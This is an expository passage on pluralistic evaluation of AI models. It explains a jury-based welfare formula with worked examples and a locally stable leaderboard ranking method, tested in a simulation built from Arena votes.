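Groups are only a rough guide to what individuals want. Sorensen and colleagues propose a "jury-pluralistic" benchmark, which estimates how much utility each member of a chosen jury gets from an answer and combines these estimates with a stated formula. The jury could represent a whole country or deliberately include more people from a group that faces online harassment.

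One family of formulas has a setting α that determines how much weight the worst-off jurors receive:

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is a juror's utility, which must be positive. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula can't be calculated directly, and W is the geometric mean. As α grows, W approaches the utility of the worst-off juror.

Suppose four jurors give a blunt answer 8 and the fifth gives it 1, while all five give a tactful answer 6.

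| α | Blunt answer | Tactful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Very large | 1 | 6 |

The average favours the blunt answer, and the other three settings favour the tactful one. This doesn't settle which setting is right, but readers can see the choice and recalculate the result with another value.

The main drawback is that an evaluator would need many judgements from each juror, or a model that predicts them, as in Jury Learning. Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping similar jurors to reduce the data needed, and having people check the predictions. They also acknowledge that jurors' numbers may not be comparable. If the fifth juror uses low numbers for everything, a large α would give that habit too much influence.

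*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that a jury takes input from many people but may produce an output that doesn't reflect the range of their opinions. The objection applies if a developer uses W to pick one answer for everyone. An evaluator can partly address it by also publishing each juror's scores. Sorensen and colleagues propose a benchmark but don't test a finished one, so it is unknown how well it would work.

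### One ranking that represents factions

A leaderboard can also represent different tastes within one list. Haghtalab and colleagues begin with two imaginary populations that rank six models, A to F.

| Population | Share of users | Orders from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 60% | ABCDEF |
| Two camps | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Varied | 10% for each order | ABCFDE, ACDFEB, ADEFBC, ADEFCB, AEBFDC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, BEDFAC, CBDFEA, CDAFBE |

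In both populations, every pair splits 60–40 in favour of the model that comes earlier in the alphabet, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F both times.

Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the varied population, everyone finds their favourite, which is A for 50%, B for 30% and C for 20%. In the population with two camps, the 40% who like F best find only their three least favourite models.

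Local stability is a test for this problem. A list of k models passes unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the population with two camps, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C, which is above the limit of one third for a list of three, so the list fails. If F replaces C, the list passes because it includes every user's favourite. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models pass for every k.

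Anonymous votes on single pairs aren't enough to check this, so Haghtalab and colleagues ask each user for several comparisons. To fill a list of k places, their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Reserve about half of the places for the first round.
2. Find a lottery over short lists of that length, such that no single model is too popular by comparison. If the lists have five places, on average no more than about a fifth of users should prefer that model to everything on a randomly drawn list.
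3. Choose one list from the lottery. It satisfies a user if their favourite on it is at least as good as their favourite on a quarter of the lottery's lists. Some list always satisfies about three-quarters of the users or more.
4. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for the others, with half as many places each time.

The result may not meet the exact limit of 1/k, but the steps imply a looser one. Suppose a share s of users are satisfied in the first round but prefer some outside model to the whole chosen list. They must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lottery's lists, so on average at least s/4 of users prefer it to a randomly drawn list. With k/2 places, the lottery limits this average to 2/k, so s is at most 8/k. The next round has a quarter of the users and half the places, which gives a limit of 4/k. The total is

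8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … = 16/k

Haghtalab and colleagues prove this limit, plus an allowance for estimating preferences from a sample. With a small allowance, the limit is about 19/k.

The method builds a ranking by making lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on, then joining them and dropping repeats. The top k models in the ranking then always contain a guaranteed list at least about a quarter as long, so the limit rises to 64/k. For a top ten, the limit is 640% of users, which is no restriction. It falls below 100% only for lists of more than 64 models, so the case for using the method on ordinary leaderboards depends on simulations.

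They also tried a simpler method that has no guarantee. It adds one model at a time, choosing each for users the earlier choices didn't satisfy.

The theoretical number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k. The table gives the numbers from sample runs with 20 models.

| Result | Simulated users | Median comparisons per user | Most comparisons by one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of five | 18,540 | 38 | 98 |
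| A ranking from joined lists | 39,080 | 24 | 95 |
| A ranking built one model at a time | 74,150 | 5 | 45 |

A good sorting method can put 20 models in complete order with at most 69 comparisons, and some users answered more than that. Five comparisons per person is more realistic, though still more than the average in Arena's early data. The site would have to choose each user's next pair based on their earlier answers, so it couldn't apply the method to votes it already has. It would need to recognise returning users, but not to know their age or background.

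### The Arena simulation

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the rankings on simulated users, not on real people's complete preferences. They took 20 leading models and the 20 largest prompt categories from a public set of Arena votes, then fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each category. Each simulated user had a random variation of one category's ranking, and categories with more votes supplied more users.

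The parameter φ controlled how much users in the same category differed. For each value of φ, the table shows the average number of pairs, out of 190, that a user would order differently from their category's ranking.

| φ | Pairs in a different order | Where the Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Top 4 and top 5 |
| 0.5 | 17 | Top 5 |
| 0.9 | 71 | Nowhere |

Both new rankings were stable at every length and every setting. The simpler method did slightly better.

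The category rankings suggest why the Bradley–Terry ranking failed. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the favourite in two categories that supplied 30% of the users, but Bradley–Terry ranked it sixth. At the lowest φ, nearly 30% of users would therefore prefer it to every model in the top four or five, which exceeds the limits of 25% for the top four and 20% for the top five. The top three passes because its limit is 33%.

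This failure probably matters little to the simulated users. In one of the two categories, the second choice was the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bradley–Terry ranked first. In the other, it was a version of GPT-4o, which Bradley–Terry ranked second. Most of the dissatisfied users could therefore find their second choice at or near the top of the list. Unlike distortion, local stability doesn't measure how much people lose, so it counts missing a slightly better version the same as missing the only useful model.

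The simulation also treats differences between prompts as differences between people. The algorithm assumes that each user always votes according to one fixed ranking, but a real user may ask for both code and poems and may prefer different models for each. Haghtalab and colleagues say the algorithm could treat each combination of person and task as a separate user, but the site would then need several comparisons for each combination.

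Local stability is also a weak standard of fairness, since a faction with 60% of users might get only one place in a top ten. Haghtalab and colleagues considered a stricter rule that gives larger factions more places, but proved that no method can reliably check whether a list of k models meets it if each user ranks only k models at a time.

### Single choices and harmful preferences

Many buyers want one model, and local stability doesn't help them choose it. For a list of one, the limit is 100% of users, so every model passes. Buyers can still use a longer list as a shortlist and test its models on their own prompts. Those who must decide without further tests need a rule, such as picking the model with the highest average score or the one with the highest score in its worst group. The ranking built for factions may place a less popular model above a more popular one.

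Representing a faction can also promote a model that harms other people. Suppose 15% of voters want help harassing strangers, who have no vote, and rank a model that provides it above all others. Local stability would require that model to appear in the top ten, because 15% is more than a tenth. An organised group that makes up more than a tenth of the voters could secure a place for its favourite model in the same way.

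Sorensen and colleagues note a similar problem with models that reproduce the spread of a population's opinions, since a common opinion can be harmful. They suggest setting limits on which answers are reasonable. Before counting anyone's preferences, a leaderboard can likewise exclude models that fail a safety test. Khalaf and colleagues' method can require a minimum score on another test, but the requirement applies to the lottery's average. A dangerous model could therefore stay in with a small probability unless the evaluator removes it beforehand.
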